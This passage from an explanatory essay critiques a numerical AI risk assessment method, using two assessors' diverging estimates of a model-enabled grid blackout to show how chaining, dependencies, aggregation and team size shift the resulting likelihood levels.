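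A's and B's estimates differ by no more than a factor of five at any step, but their final results differ by a factor of 188. A's result falls in LL-4 and B's in LL-6. For a "severe" harm, these correspond to risk levels 3 and 5 in the risk matrix.

For the third step, the assessors used the same test result as evidence: red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) got past a safety filter 30% of the time. A used 30% as the estimate. B assumed that attackers would try six times, which gives an 88% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7^6) if the attempts are independent. Wisakanto and colleagues use a figure similar to the 30% to show how test results can support an estimate.

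A and B can probably resolve this disagreement about exposure by talking. If A accepts B's reasoning, A's total rises to about 1 in 11,000, which is still LL-4. The remaining gap, a factor of 64, comes from questions that can't be answered with any existing test, such as how many skilled attackers will want to black out a region.

Multiplying the percentages for each step is correct only if each percentage assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. Suppose an attacker has to get past three safeguards, each of which fails half the time. If they fail independently, the attacker has a 12.5% chance. But suppose there is an even chance that the attacker knows a trick that beats each safeguard 95% of the time. Without the trick, each one fails only 5% of the time. Each safeguard still fails half the time on average, but the attacker's chance of getting past all three is now about 43%.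 Wisakanto and colleagues tell assessors to consider such dependencies, but two careful people could easily disagree about how strong they are.

The number of steps can also affect the answer. An assessor who cautiously caps each step at 90% will put a chain of three almost certain steps at 73% and a chain of ten at 35%. An assessor can therefore lower the estimate by adding steps, deliberately or by accident.

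### From several estimates to one rating

When a team's ratings differ a lot, Wisakanto and colleagues have its members compare their reasoning and revise their estimates. The members don't have to agree, and if their estimates still differ, the team uses the highest well-justified one to avoid underestimating the risk.

In the blackout example, that means B's 1 in 180, or LL-6. Averaging the two original probabilities gives about 1 in 350, which is also LL-6, but their geometric mean is about 1 in 2,400, or LL-5. The rating therefore depends partly on how the team combines its members' estimates.

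Larger teams will also tend to report higher risks if the highest estimate is chosen. Suppose that, even after discussion, each assessor's error has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, as assumed earlier for a speculative hazard. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the higher of two estimates will typically be about 4 times too high, and the highest of five about 15 times too high. A company that assigns two assessors to its old model and five to its new one could conclude that the risk has risen when only the team's size has changed. The method has assessors record who was on the team, so a careful reader can at least notice this.

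The method's summary can instead understate risk. For each part of the assessment, the final report card gives the highest risk level of any one scenario, rather than the combined risk. Suppose a team finds 50 independent ways for a model to cause a "severe" harm, each with a 1 in 150 chance. Each scenario is LL-6 and gets a risk level of 5, so the report card shows 5. But the chance that at least one of them happens is 28%, which is LL-8 and would get a 7. The number of scenarios in each cell of the matrix is in a separate table, not on the report card.

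### Visible disagreement or unearned precision

Without the numbers, A and B might never have discovered that they disagreed, because both of their estimates are a "remote chance" on the British yardstick and "exceptionally unlikely" on the IPCC's scale. The step-by-step estimates also show where A and B disagree most, so they know which evidence to look for.

This is the best argument for the method, and it applies even if both estimates are poor. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that rough estimates with written reasons are a better basis for decisions than intuition or a statement that a harm is "plausible". They don't claim that the estimates are precise or that another team would reproduce them exactly.

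Whether a disagreement matters depends on the decision. For a loss of $7 billion, the bottom of the "severe" level, A's original estimate implies an expected loss of about $210,000 over five years, and B's implies about $39 million. Both should support a safeguard that halves the risk for $50,000, but only B should support it at $1 million. A manager who saw only the rating "very low" wouldn't know which of these situations the company was in.

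Wisakanto and colleagues also argue that for global catastrophes, the size of the harm and a reasoned case that it could happen matter more than a precise probability. This is true if the alternative is to ignore such risks until someone can measure them. But the probability's order of magnitude still matters, because the expected number of deaths depends on it, and a government with a limited budget has to decide which risks to tackle first.

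Supporters also say that numbers make forecasts checkable, which is true for common events but not for those at the lower levels of this scale. Suppose assessors give many independent hazards an annual probability of 1 in 10,000, when the true figure is 1 in 1,000. They would have to rate about 3,000 hazards to have a 95% chance of seeing even one happen within the year. One event wouldn't prove the ratings wrong, because there would be a 26% chance of seeing at least one even if they were right.

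Predictions about the early steps in a chain are easier to check. Within a few years, it should be clear whether a model can help people break into grid controls, and testers can measure how often they get past its safeguards. But experts who predict these steps well may not do as well on later ones, such as how many people a blackout would kill. Wisakanto and colleagues call for future research on better ways to calibrate experts and validate their predictions.

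The main objection is that the numbers look more exact than they are. As with the ranges printed beside intelligence labels, readers may mistake "1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100" for the assessors' margin of error, even though one of the two assessors put the probability far below that range. Wisakanto and colleagues defend the broad levels as a simple way to allow for limited precision without requiring assessors to work out their own margins of error. But the width of a level doesn't change with how much an assessor knows, and the researchers suggest studying whether assessors could also report error bars.

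The rater's incentives can distort a rating whether it is expressed in words or numbers. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that badly aligned incentives could seriously degrade the ratings, and a developer that assesses its own model has a reason to prefer a low one. Critics can dispute a number more easily than "very low", which is compatible with almost any estimate. However, a company could use a number such as "1 in 100,000" to reassure people who can't check it.

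Publishing the individual estimates would make them hard to mistake for a measurement and would give outsiders specific numbers to challenge. "Two assessors, 1 in 33,000 and 1 in 180" is no longer than a likelihood level with its range, and it gives readers a reason to ask why the estimates are so far apart.
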